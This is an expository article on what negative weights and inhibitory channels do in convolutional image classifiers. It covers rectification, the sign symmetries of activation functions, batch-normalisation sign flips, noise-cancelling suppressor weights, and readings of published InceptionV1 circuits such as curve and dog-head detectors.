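# Negative weights and inhibitory channels in convolutional networks

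## What a negative weight does, and the question it raises

A convolutional neural network is an artificial neural network used mainly to process images. It takes in a picture as an array of numbers and passes it through a sequence of layers. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score for each class of object. Many classifiers learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training automatically adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly each part of one layer affects each part of the next. A positive weight raises the activity of the receiving part, and a negative weight lowers it.

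About half of the weights in a typical deep network are negative, according to Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, and in models trained on ImageNet the negative weights are a slight majority. This share alone shows little, because training normally starts from random weights that are also about half negative. But an explanation that mentions only excitation leaves out about half of the connections. Researchers often explain networks this way, for example by saying that a rabbit detector gets its input from detectors for ears, legs and eyes, and that an eye detector gets its input from curves. Hamblin and colleagues call this "composition-by-parts" and argue that it is fundamentally incomplete. Researchers disagree about what the negative weights do.

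### Channels, weights and rectification

Each layer of a convolutional network consists of channels. A channel applies the same filter at every position in the image, and its output is a map of how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. The patterns are edges and patches of colour in the early layers, and later include curves and then dog heads. The word "unit" can mean a whole channel or a single output neuron within it.

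Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights* that the weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Each pair of input and output channels has its own small grid of weights. In a layer with 5×5 filters, the grid has 25 entries, one for each position at which the upstream channel (the one that sends the signal) can affect the target unit (the one that receives it). The grid is a single number only when the filters are 1×1, so speaking of "the weight" from one channel to another is a simplification for any larger filter.

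A unit computes its output in two steps. It first multiplies each input by the corresponding weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias, which training also sets. This sum, called the pre-activation, can be negative. The unit then applies an activation function, which in the networks discussed here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

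The second step affects most of what a unit computes. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) plotted the pre-activations of one curve-detecting unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied closely. The mean was about −200, and the unit fired in 11% of cases. Images with pre-activations near zero tended to show straight lines. For the large majority of inputs, then, the next layer receives a zero whether the unit was close to firing or far from it.

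### A worked example

Suppose a target unit z has two upstream channels, a and b, each either silent (0) or active (1). The weight from a is 2, the weight from b is −3, and there is no bias, so z = ReLU(2a − 3b).

| Active channels | Pre-activation | Output z | Output without the weight −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a and b | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| b alone | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

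The weight −3 changes the output only in the row where a and b are both active, reducing it from 2 to 0. When b alone is active, the weight lowers the pre-activation to −3, but z would have been 0 anyway.

The same holds for larger units. Let p be the sum of the target's other inputs, including the bias, and let q be the amount the upstream channel subtracts. If p is zero or less, the subtraction has no effect on the output. If p is positive, the output falls by p or q, whichever is smaller. In the example, the output falls by 2 although b subtracts 3, so a weight of −2 would give the same outputs on these four inputs, while a weight of −1 would only halve the response. Positive weights are not limited in this way, because an active channel with a large enough positive weight can by itself make a silent unit fire.

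A negative weight therefore affects a unit's output only when there is a positive contribution for it to reduce. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this contribution the "positive potential". It can come from another active channel (as it does here), an average over the previous layer, or the bias. The simplest case uses the bias, as in ReLU(1 − 3b), which is 1 when channel b is silent and 0 when it is active.

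No arrangement of positive weights could reproduce the table. If every weight is zero or positive, raising an input can never lower an output, however many layers the network has, because ReLU never falls as its argument rises. Activating b could therefore never take z from 2 to 0. In *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that networks with no negative weights and activation functions that never decrease are not universal approximators, meaning that there are functions they cannot closely approximate at any size. So a network needs some negative weights, but any particular one may not be doing what −3 does in the table.

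### What the channel detects and what the target encodes

Discussions of inhibition often run two questions together. One is what the upstream channel b detects. The other is what the target z encodes.

Since b is the output of a ReLU, it is never negative, and when it is active, its own pattern has occurred. If b responds to spaniel snouts, it remains a spaniel-snout detector even when one of its outgoing connections has a negative weight. The target z in the example encodes "a and not b", so its activity indicates that a's pattern is present and b's is missing. Hesse and colleagues would say that z encodes the absence of b's concept, since adding the concept lowers z. Their example is an Irish setter, which a network can recognise partly by the setter's own snout and feet and partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts. The setter unit encodes this absence using an upstream channel that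 responds when those snouts are present.

This clean division depends on rectification. With an activation function that also passes negative values, such as the hyperbolic tangent or leaky ReLU, a unit can encode a feature's presence as negative activity and its absence as positive activity. Hesse and colleagues warn that the sign of such a unit's activity no longer shows whether the feature is present.

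The phrase "inhibitory channel" can also mislead, because one channel normally has both positive and negative outgoing weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe two parallel pathways in InceptionV1, one for dog heads that face left and one for dog heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and at the end both excite a unit that responds to a dog head in either pose. A channel for left-facing heads is therefore excitatory for some targets and inhibitory for others. Similarly, earlier detectors in the same network excite curve detectors of a similar orientation and inhibit those of the opposing orientation.

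Under Dale's law, a biological neuron sends out either only excitatory or only inhibitory signals. Ordinary training doesn't impose this rule on a convolutional network, but some channels come closer to following it than others. In *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce measure how close they come using what they call a Dale index.

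Even between a single pair of channels, the weights can be positive at some positions and negative at others. Between an early and a later curve detector of the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found positive weights along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. Over two layers, the sign can also depend on the image. Voss and colleagues describe units that detect object boundaries by a change from fine to coarse texture, in whichever direction the change runs. Fine texture excites such a unit by one route and inhibits it by another, depending on context, and the two effects nearly cancel when one multiplies the weights across both layers. "Inhibitory" is therefore a safe description of a connection at a given position, but at best an average when applied to a whole channel.

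### Three readings of the same weight

Suppose that b detects something and that a negative weight from b to z lowers z when b is active. Interpretability researchers have offered three explanations for why training would produce that weight, and each implies a different effect from removing it.

On the first reading, b is a detector whose function is to rule something out. Real images contain things that look enough like the target's pattern to excite it, and b detects exactly those. Hamblin and colleagues propose a strong version of this view, in which a feature has an "inhibitory feature surround", a range of patterns that inhibition excludes, and this is how networks arrive at units with narrow and varied selectivity. The idea has some history. Olah and colleagues credit Gabriel Goh with finding the first recurring circuit pattern in their project, the use of negative weights for specialization.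 If this reading is right, removing the weight should make the target fire on images that contain both a and b and leave its response to other images unchanged. We should be able to predict which images will be affected from what b detects. The reading also requires a and b to occur together in practice, because otherwise the −3 weight never stops the target from firing.

The second reading treats b as one end of an axis. For example, suppose s measures how much brighter an image patch is on its left side than on its right. Since s can be negative and a rectified channel can only pass on positive values, the network needs two channels to carry it: ReLU(s) for light-to-dark edges and ReLU(−s) for dark-to-light ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives back s, so a target that depends on s will have a weight w from the first channel and −w from the second. On this reading, the negative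 weight supplies half of the measurement of s, and b is an ordinary edge detector at the other end of the axis. First-layer edge filters often come in such mirrored pairs.

Here the two channels can never be active at the same position, so the "a and b" row of the table never occurs for this pair. Deleting the negative weight would not change the response of a target with no other input. If the target has other inputs, the reversed edge would no longer inhibit it, and it would respond too strongly to some images that contain one. But anyone who knew what excites the target could have predicted those images by swapping light and dark.

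According to the third reading, the negative weight only cleans up a signal. One version of this reading comes from statistics, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest example. One input is x₁ = s + d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance, and the other is x₂ = d. Weights of 1 and −1 recover s exactly. The two weights are equal in magnitude, although x₂ contains no information about s. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a medical equivalent. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but a good model still has to adjust for age because normal blood pressure changes with it. In photographs, the disturbance could be lighting or weather. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) conclude that the disturbance largely determines the direction of a linear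 model's weight vector. If the −1 weight in the first example is deleted, the output becomes s + d, so the error equals d whether or not the signal is present.

The disturbance can also come from inside the network. Networks seem to store more features than they have channels (superposition), and features that share channels interfere. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars, and found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. A target that uses one of these mixed units to detect dogs will also receive some signal from cars, which a negative weight from another car-responsive channel can cancel. Removing that weight would make the target respond to cars. If the network had enough channels to keep the two features separate, the weight would be unnecessary.

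We would expect false responses after removing either a detector that rules something out or a weight that cancels a leak, so false responses alone cannot distinguish the two. The target would respond falsely in the first case because the images contain things that are easy to confuse, and in the second because of how the network stores its features. Shared noise is easier to distinguish from these, at least in principle. In the worked example, b is informative about z because an active b means that z is 0, whereas in the noise example d may be entirely independent of s.

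Some circuits fit more than one reading. The left-facing and right-facing dog heads could be two ends of an axis of pose, or they could be rivals that each pathway has to exclude. The second reading is supported by the fact that a photograph can contain two dogs facing in opposite directions, whereas a single patch cannot have two opposite arrangements of light and dark at once. Olah and colleagues note that the mutual inhibition gives the circuit some of the properties of an exclusive "or". The same answer does not have to hold for a whole network, or even for all the outgoing weights of one channel. The disagreement is largely about which case is typical, and whether that changes between early and late layers.

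Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, and each leaves something open that the next can address. Theory comes first because it establishes what a weight's sign can mean once a network rectifies its activations. Direct readings of the weights show which units suppress which others, but not whether the suppression matters on real inputs. Visualisation shows the patterns that lower a unit's activation, and attribution shows the image regions that contribute to it. Pasting the suppressing patterns into photographs tests whether the unit's response falls, and ablating the negative weights tests how they affect the unit and the network's accuracy. Small trained models come next because their designers know every feature and can tell which negative weights reflect interference. The least direct evidence comes last, from networks whose weights are constrained in sign and from recordings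 of the visual cortex.

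## What theory says about the sign of a channel

A weight's negative sign may reflect what a network computes, or only how someone wrote the network down. If changing the weights can make a negative weight positive without changing the output for any possible input, the sign is a convention, and explanations of what the channel does should not rely on it. Whether such a change exists depends mainly on the activation function.

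### Flipping a unit's signs

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It is an odd function, so tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). Suppose a tanh unit computes h = tanh(wx + b) and passes h on with weight v. If we reverse the signs of w, b and v, the unit outputs −h and the next layer multiplies it by −v, so the contribution is still vh. Such a flip can therefore make a negative outgoing weight positive without changing the network's output, and a layer of n units has 2ⁿ equivalent versions that differ only in their signs. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) shows that, outside a negligible set of degenerate weights, the outputs at finitely many sample points determine every weight in the network up to these flips and the order of the units.

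Flipping the signs of a ReLU unit's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights can change the function the network computes, because ReLU(−3) is 0 whereas −ReLU(3) is −3. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(αu) = α ReLU(u) for any α > 0. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) groups all the networks reachable through such rescaling into a "scale orbit". Moving along the orbit can change the size of a weight but never its sign. According to *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020), rescaling by a negative factor preserves the function only if the unit's activation changes from ReLU to min(0, x).

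So in a rectified network the sign of an outgoing weight means something, while its size, taken alone, does not. A weight of −3 from a channel becomes −0.3 if the channel's own incoming weights and bias grow tenfold. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists the symmetries of several activation functions:

| Activation | Change to one unit that leaves the network the same | Can it reverse an outgoing sign? |
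|---|---|---|
| tanh, sine | Multiply incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights by −1 | Yes |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Multiply incoming weights and bias by α > 0, divide outgoing weights by α | No |
| GELU, SiLU | None of this kind | No |

GELU and SiLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU that are common in language models, can output small negative values. SiLU(−1) is about −0.27, so when a unit's pre-activation is −1, an outgoing weight of −3 raises the target by about 0.8. Language models appear to use these negative values. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2026) zeroed only the negative pre-activations of a small set of units, about 1% of each layer they treated, and the models' grammar became much worse. They saw no comparable loss of grammar when they did the same to randomly chosen units.

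### Half an axis per channel

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, put the ReLU case geometrically. Picture the activity of a layer as a point in a space with one coordinate per channel. The transformations that ReLU tolerates are exactly those that map the positive half of each coordinate axis onto the positive half of some coordinate axis. ReLU therefore singles out half-lines, which is why a signed quantity u, such as the brightness difference across an edge, takes two channels:

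u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u).

A target is free to weight the two halves as it likes. With weights v₁ and v₂, the contribution is

v₁ ReLU(u) + v₂ ReLU(−u) = ½(v₁ − v₂) u + ½(v₁ + v₂) |u|.

Weights of 1 and −1 give u, while weights of 1 and 1 give |u|, the strength of the edge regardless of its direction. Weights of 2 and −3 give 2.5u − 0.5|u|, which is mostly the signed value u, with a small negative response to edges in either direction. So the opposite-sign reading is a claim about a pair of weights. Checking it requires finding the partner channel and putting both channels on the same scale, because rescaling one of them changes the ratio of the weights.

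In principle, each training run could give a network's channels different directions. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small convolutional network to the later layers of another. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, but from different random starts. They allowed only a reordering and a positive rescaling of the channels between the two halves. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10%. An unrestricted linear map did better, so the channels do not match one to one, but a good part of what a channel's positive direction means seems to recur across training runs.

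Rectification fixes a channel's sign only because the unit is silent on some of its inputs. Suppose a unit's pre-activation u lies between 0 and 10 on every image. ReLU never changes u, so the unit could compute 10 − u instead, and the network's output would stay the same if the outgoing weight v were negated and 10v were added to the next bias. The unit would then respond most strongly when u is low, and an excitatory connection would become inhibitory. A channel that is almost always active is close to this case, while the curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues measured, which fired in 11% of cases, is far from it.

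Other coincidences can have a similar effect. If three units have equal outgoing weights and their pre-activations uᵢ add up to zero on every input, then the sum of ReLU(uᵢ) equals the sum of ReLU(−uᵢ), and one can replace all three detectors with their mirror images without changing the outgoing weights. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) studies networks that have more freedom than reordering and positive rescaling. In its experiments on untrained networks, extra freedom of some kind became more likely with depth and less likely with width.

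### Batch normalisation can reverse every sign

There is also a practical trap. Many convolutional networks place a step called batch normalisation between a convolution and its ReLU. For each channel it subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. Once training has ended, μ and σ are constants, so one can merge the whole step into the convolution. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) gives the merged weights as

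W̃ = γW / √(σ² + ε),

where ε is a small constant. The square root is always positive, but nothing in ordinary training keeps γ positive. *Holistic Filter Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which removes channels whose scale is close to zero, accordingly works with the absolute value of γ.

Suppose the stored weights into a unit are 2 and −3, and the normalisation divides by a square root of 1 and multiplies by a γ of −0.5. Merging the normalisation into the weights gives −1 and 1.5, the weights the unit effectively applies. A researcher who read the stored weights would confuse excitation with inhibition for every input to that unit. The stored sign is a matter of convention, as in a tanh network, because reversing the signs of W, μ and γ together leaves the layer's output unchanged. Only the signs of the merged weights are therefore worth interpreting. If the normalisation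 comes after the ReLU, one has to merge it into the next layer instead, where a negative γ reverses the signs of the channel's outgoing weights.

### Output weights are relative

The last layer of a classifier has no ReLU. It produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Adding the same vector c to every class's weight vector changes every logit by the same amount, c·h, where h is the vector of channel activities. The probabilities therefore stay the same here too. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) calls this a translation symmetry.

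For example, a channel might have weights of −1, −2 and −4 to three classes. Adding 5 to each gives 4, 3 and 1. This changes the signs but keeps the differences between the weights, so the channel still favours the first class over the third by the same amount.

If the channel's activity rises slightly, the probability pᵢ of class i changes at the rate pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄), where wᵢ is the channel's weight to class i and w̄ is the average of its weights to all the classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. The channel therefore lowers a class's probability whenever its weight to that class is below this average, whatever the weight's sign. The average depends on the image, so the same weight can lower a class's probability in one image and raise it in another.

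Counts of negative output weights are hard to interpret for this reason, and training makes them harder still. Kunin and colleagues show that, in the limit of very small training steps, the loss never changes the sum of a channel's weights over the classes. Weight decay, a common practice that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pulls that sum towards zero. A channel whose weights sum to zero must have some negative weights if it has any positive ones. Suppose such a channel has a weight of 9 for one class out of 1,000 and about −0.009 for each of the other 999. Then 99.9% of its output weights are negative, although it plainly supports one class. Subtracting each channel's mean over the classes puts the weights into a standard form, but it leaves this example unchanged because the mean is already zero. A useful summary therefore has to take account of the size of the weights as well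 as their sign.

The common shift can also vary from image to image. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the loss unchanged but can alter each logit's gradient arbitrarily. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that in trained networks the shift reflects the image's contrast and sharpness, even though the loss doesn't depend on the shift. This matters for the test of encoded absence that Hesse and colleagues propose, in which one adds a concept to an image and checks whether a unit's activation falls. When the unit is a class logit, one should also check that the other logits did not fall by the same amount. Hidden units don't have this problem, because ReLU compares each pre-activation with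 a fixed zero.

### Why a network needs negative weights at all

Although many signs can be changed, the theorem of Wang and colleagues shows that a network cannot do without negative weights. Its proof builds on the fact that, in a network without them, raising some input coordinates and lowering none can never lower an output. This holds whatever the biases, because a bias adds the same amount before and after the change.

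The exclusive "or", XOR, breaks the order. It is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Since (0,0) is below (1,0) and (1,0) is below (1,1), a network F without negative weights must satisfy

F(0,0) ≤ F(1,0) ≤ F(1,1),

whereas XOR requires 0, 1, 0. At one of these points or another the network is wrong by at least 0.5, however large it is. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a deer for which straight green leaves and curved red leaves are toxic, while curved green and straight red ones are safe.

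They also derive geometric limits. With two inputs, a network without negative weights cannot produce a boundary that slopes upwards, enclose a region on all sides, or give one class two separate regions. The same limits hold for convolutional networks. The limit on enclosed regions is relevant to the narrow selectivity that Hamblin and colleagues attribute to inhibition, because a unit that responds to a pattern only within a certain range, and stops responding when any part of the input becomes too strong, needs a negative weight somewhere before its output.

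One negative weight is enough for XOR on its four inputs:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The second hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 cancels the response that the first unit would otherwise produce. This is a detector that rules something out. But another network gives the same four answers:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Here the negative weights are one layer earlier, where they measure the two ends of the axis x₁ − x₂. The theorem requires at least one negative weight but doesn't determine which layer it is in or which of the readings it fits. It also doesn't explain why about half of the weights in a trained network are negative.

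The theorem also applies to only one output value at a time, while a classifier compares several. Let the score for "exactly one input is on" be x₁ + x₂, and let the score for the other class be 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5. Every weight is positive. With no inputs on, the scores are 0 and 0.5. With one on, they are 1 and 0.5, and with both on, 2 and 2.5. The higher score is correct each time. XOR requires a subtraction somewhere, and here the comparison between the two scores provides it.

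### Rewriting a network without inhibition

The strongest formal case against treating inhibitory detectors as intrinsic to a network comes from *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026), which rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights. The result matches the original network's output on every input.

The derivation starts with a single unit. Let p be the sum of its positive contributions and n the total size of its negative ones. Then

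ReLU(p − n) = max(p − n, 0) = max(p, n) − n.

The last step adds n to both entries of the maximum and subtracts it again outside. For the unit ReLU(2a − 3b) with both channels active (a = b = 1), this gives max(2, 3) − 3 = 0, which matches ReLU(2 − 3) = 0. Neither max(p, n) nor n can fall when an input rises.

To carry this through many layers, replace every activity a with a pair, a⁺ and a⁻, whose difference is a. Split the weights in the same way, W = W⁺ − W⁻, with both parts non-negative. The next layer then computes

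z⁺ = W⁺a⁺ + W⁻a⁻,

z⁻ = W⁻a⁺ + W⁺a⁻,

and the new pair of activities is max(z⁺, z⁻) and z⁻. What used to be a negative weight is now a positive weight that crosses from one stream to the other. At the end, the original output is g − h, where g and h are the outputs of the two streams. In this version of the network no channel ever lowers the activity of another, and the only subtraction takes place after the last layer. If inhibition can disappear without any change in the output, the argument goes, then "inhibitory detector" describes a notation.

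The rewritten unit still compares p with n. The original unit fires when p exceeds n, and the rewritten unit computes their maximum, which depends on which is larger. When b becomes more active, n grows, and the difference max(p, n) − n shrinks by exactly as much as z did before. The rewriting preserves every difference a⁺ − a⁻, so it also preserves how each activity depends on the others, including the fact that an active b lowers z. It moves the comparison from the weights to the activation function. Building the maximum out of ReLUs would reintroduce the minus sign, since max(p, n) = ReLU(p − n) + n.

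In the rewritten version, adding the same amount to both members of a pair does not affect the output. Zimmermann and Loho have to use this freedom to subtract a shared amount from both, because otherwise the activities in a deep network tend to explode. The value of either stream alone is therefore no more intrinsic than the sign it replaced.

Still, the pair keeps information that ReLU discards. A unit with p = 2 and n = 3 outputs zero, as does a unit with no input, but their pairs are (3, 3) and (0, 0). Zimmermann and Loho used the pairs to draw heat maps of the image regions that matter for a class. On VGG16, an image classifier, the brightest point of their best map was inside the object in 93.8% of test images, against 88.7% for the best existing method they compared. Their procedure includes other adjustments, so the gain doesn't isolate the contribution of the units that output zero.

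They also trained a model from scratch on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the difference between two networks' outputs as its output. One network received the image and the other received its inverse, in which blank areas are bright. The first learned to respond to strokes that were present and the second to strokes that were missing. The separation is striking, but the set-up encourages it because inverting the image turns missing ink into an ordinary positive input.

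The algebra refutes the idea that inhibition is located in a particular connection. But it is the same whether n comes from a detector that rules something out, from the far end of an axis, or from noise, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these three readings.

### Weights that cancel noise

The noise example from statistics, with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, is the clearest case of a large negative weight from an input unrelated to the target s. Any weighted sum of the two inputs is

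w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d.

The weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ equals s for all values of s and d only when the weights are 1 and −1, respectively. When s and d are independent, x₂ helps to estimate s only in combination with x₁. For example, if x₁ is 5, then s is 1 when x₂ is 4 and 0 when x₂ is 5. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. The name can mislead here, because x₂ suppresses the noise in the estimate, not the response to s.

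Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, trace this example to work by Haufe and colleagues from 2014 and generalise it. In their version, s is a class label of −1 or 1. The first input is s plus noise with standard deviation σ₁, the second is pure noise with standard deviation σ₂, and the two noises have a correlation of c. The weights of the best possible classifier then stand in the ratio

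w₂/w₁ = −cσ₁/σ₂.

The sign of w₂ is opposite to that of the correlation between the two noises, and w₂ is zero if they are uncorrelated. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which Wilming and colleagues use for illustration, a correlation of 0.8 gives the uninformative input a weight slightly larger in magnitude than that of the informative one. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by varying how strongly the noise enters each input. Cancelling noise can therefore require either a positive or a negative weight, so a negative sign alone is not evidence of noise cancellation.

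Many standard methods for explaining a model assign importance to x₂. Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for several of them, including the gradient and a method that removes an input and measures how much the error grows. In a linear model, removing an input is an ablation that sets its weight to zero. The error grows when the noise is correlated, so an increase in error after ablation doesn't prove that the removed channel detected anything related to the target.

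Whether this is a fault in the methods depends on what one wants to know. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. By that standard, x₂ should get no importance. But the model cannot recover s without x₂, so it would be wrong to leave x₂ out when tracing a circuit. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* defines one set for features that are related to the target and another for features that influence the model. Influence on the model does not imply a relation to the target, so a weight of −1 does not show that x₂ detects evidence against s.

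Haufe and colleagues proposed computing the covariance between each input and the model's output instead of reading the weight. For x₂ this is the covariance of d and s, which is zero. By contrast, the detector ReLU(2a − 3b), which rules out b, outputs 0 whenever b is active, so b and the output have a negative covariance as long as the unit ever fires. The two ends of an axis also covary negatively, so covariance can identify a channel that only cancels noise but cannot distinguish one that rules something out from one that marks the opposite end of an axis. The method was designed for linear models, and a real channel might cancel noise on some images and rule out a rival on others. It also requires images, since the covariance can't be computed from the weights alone.

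## Reading suppression off the weights

The most direct way to find out what a negative weight does is to look at it. This practice largely began with Circuits, a series of articles on InceptionV1 that a group based mainly at OpenAI published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. Researchers had often drawn the weights of a network's first layer, which connect to red, green and blue pixel values and so look like small pictures, but they rarely looked at the weights of later layers. *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the series, describes reading algorithms from those later weights as new, as far as its authors knew.

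Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a two-step procedure of understanding the neurons and then the weights that connect them. The neurons come first because a weight of −0.4 between two unlabelled channels is hard to interpret. To label a channel, the Circuits researchers used photographs that activate it strongly, drawn test patterns, and feature visualisation, in which an optimiser changes an image, starting from noise, to make the channel respond as strongly as possible. They then picked the upstream channels with the largest weights to a target unit and drew the grid of weights from each, reading positive entries as excitation and negative ones as inhibition.

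### Kernels with many channels

Many units in InceptionV1 sit behind a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution that reduces a layer's channels to a much smaller number before a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution. The few channels in the bottleneck tend to mix unrelated features, which makes them hard to label. The Circuits researchers therefore multiplied the two sets of weights and read the product, which they call expanded weights, as if it connected the wider layer directly to the target. The same method can be applied across several layers. In practice, one replaces every ReLU with a linear operation and takes a gradient.

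The sign of an expanded weight can be misleading when the expansion ignores a ReLU. Suppose an upstream channel has a weight of −2 to a bottleneck unit, which has a weight of −3 to the target. The expanded weight is their product, +6, which looks like excitation. But the upstream channel can only reduce the bottleneck unit's suppression of the target, and it has no effect if the bottleneck unit is already inactive.

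Expanded weights are most helpful when many connections serve the same purpose. The channel mixed3b 208 (the name gives the layer and the channel number) responds to a patch that is black and white in the centre. Its strongest inputs come from detectors that compare black-and-white areas with coloured ones. *Visualizing Weights* shows that these connections, traced back one more layer, add up to a test for the absence of colour in the centre. A simpler unit in the previous layer, mixed3a, tests for absence directly, and is about as clear an example as weights alone can give. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it roughly computes "none of these colours". Any positive activation has to come from its bias or some smaller positive weights.

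The method fails on boundary detectors, because excitation and inhibition by fine texture cancel in the product. *Visualizing Weights* suggests some remedies, such as computing the largest gradient that any input can produce between two units, or the gradient on one particular image.

When a family of targets has too many inputs to draw, one can sort the inputs into groups with one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation. For target t, position (x, y) and upstream channel c, it approximates the weights as

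W[t, x, y, c] ≈ Σₖ Sₖ[t, x, y] · Cₖ[c], with Cₖ[c] ≥ 0.

Here the nonnegative Cₖ lists how much each channel belongs to group k, and Sₖ, which can be negative, maps where that group excites or inhibits each target.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) applies this to a family of fifteen channels in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other. Two groups of input channels account for most of the connections to these detectors. Synthetic images confirmed that one group responds to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, largely regardless of orientation. Wherever the fine-texture group excites a detector, the coarse-texture group inhibits it, and the two groups' weights have opposite signs at almost every position. The article reports the same near-symmetry in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNet.

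Because of this near-symmetry, the opposite-sign pair can also be read as a single axis from coarse to fine. If the fine map is S and the coarse map is −S, the two terms add up to S · (C_fine − C_coarse). The factorisation produces two detectors because it doesn't allow a channel to belong to a group negatively. A method without that restriction could represent the same weights as one signed feature. Deciding which description is better requires testing on images, since a patch with both coarse shapes and fine texture may activate both groups at once, which is impossible for the two ends of a single axis.

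### What the published circuits contain

The curve detectors of mixed3b are the best-known case. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show all the weights between four early and four late curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. The early detector with the same orientation excites each late detector, and the other three inhibit it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues explain the positive weights as a search for small tangent curves along the larger one. They describe the negative weights but don't say which mistaken response those weights prevent.

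Two arcs that bend in opposite directions share a tangent where they touch, so line detectors, which help to excite the curve detectors, will respond to both. Inhibition from the opposing curve may therefore serve to rule out a pattern that is easy to confuse with the target curve. Alternatively, the two directions of bending could be opposite ends of a single axis with a straight line in the middle, which fits Cammarata and colleagues' finding that pre-activations near zero tend to go with straight lines. The inhibition from curves at right angles favours the first explanation, because a single axis would not predict it.

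In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding by setting the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand. The hand-made detectors respond to synthetic curves much as the originals do, over a range of radii and orientations. Rohin Shah, who summarised the series in the Alignment Newsletter, says the reconstruction has around 50,000 parameters and lacks the original's robustness to colours and textures. The reconstruction is good evidence that the authors understood the circuit as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the negative weights.

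Colour detectors hint that the role of inhibition changes with depth. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* describes units that respond to one hue in the centre of a patch and the opposing hue around it. The unit for the same hue in the previous layer excites each one. In early layers, inhibition comes from very different hues, as one would expect if the units marked opposite ends of a colour axis. In later layers, the weights from very different hues are close to zero and inhibition comes from similar hues. Olah and colleagues explain that the network has already separated the very different colours by then. The later inhibition seems to rule out near misses, although Olah and colleagues chose these units because their wiring was simple.

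In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe the mutual inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing dog-head pathways as "sharpening the contrast". They were surprised that training had produced it, since the network could have accepted eyes, fur and a snout in any order. The unit that responds to both poses is also sensitive to position. Its excitatory regions extend from the centre in different directions for the two kinds of head, so the snouts can fall on the same point. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights, but they note that parts of heads also reach the later detectors by more direct routes that bypass both pathways. Editing the mutual inhibition might therefore have less effect than one would expect from the diagram.

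In other circuits, negative weights make a unit selective for the positions of objects. Some units respond to a person on a particular side of an animal. The same human detectors excite such a unit when the person appears on that side of the window and inhibit it when the person appears on the other side. Dog detectors do the reverse.

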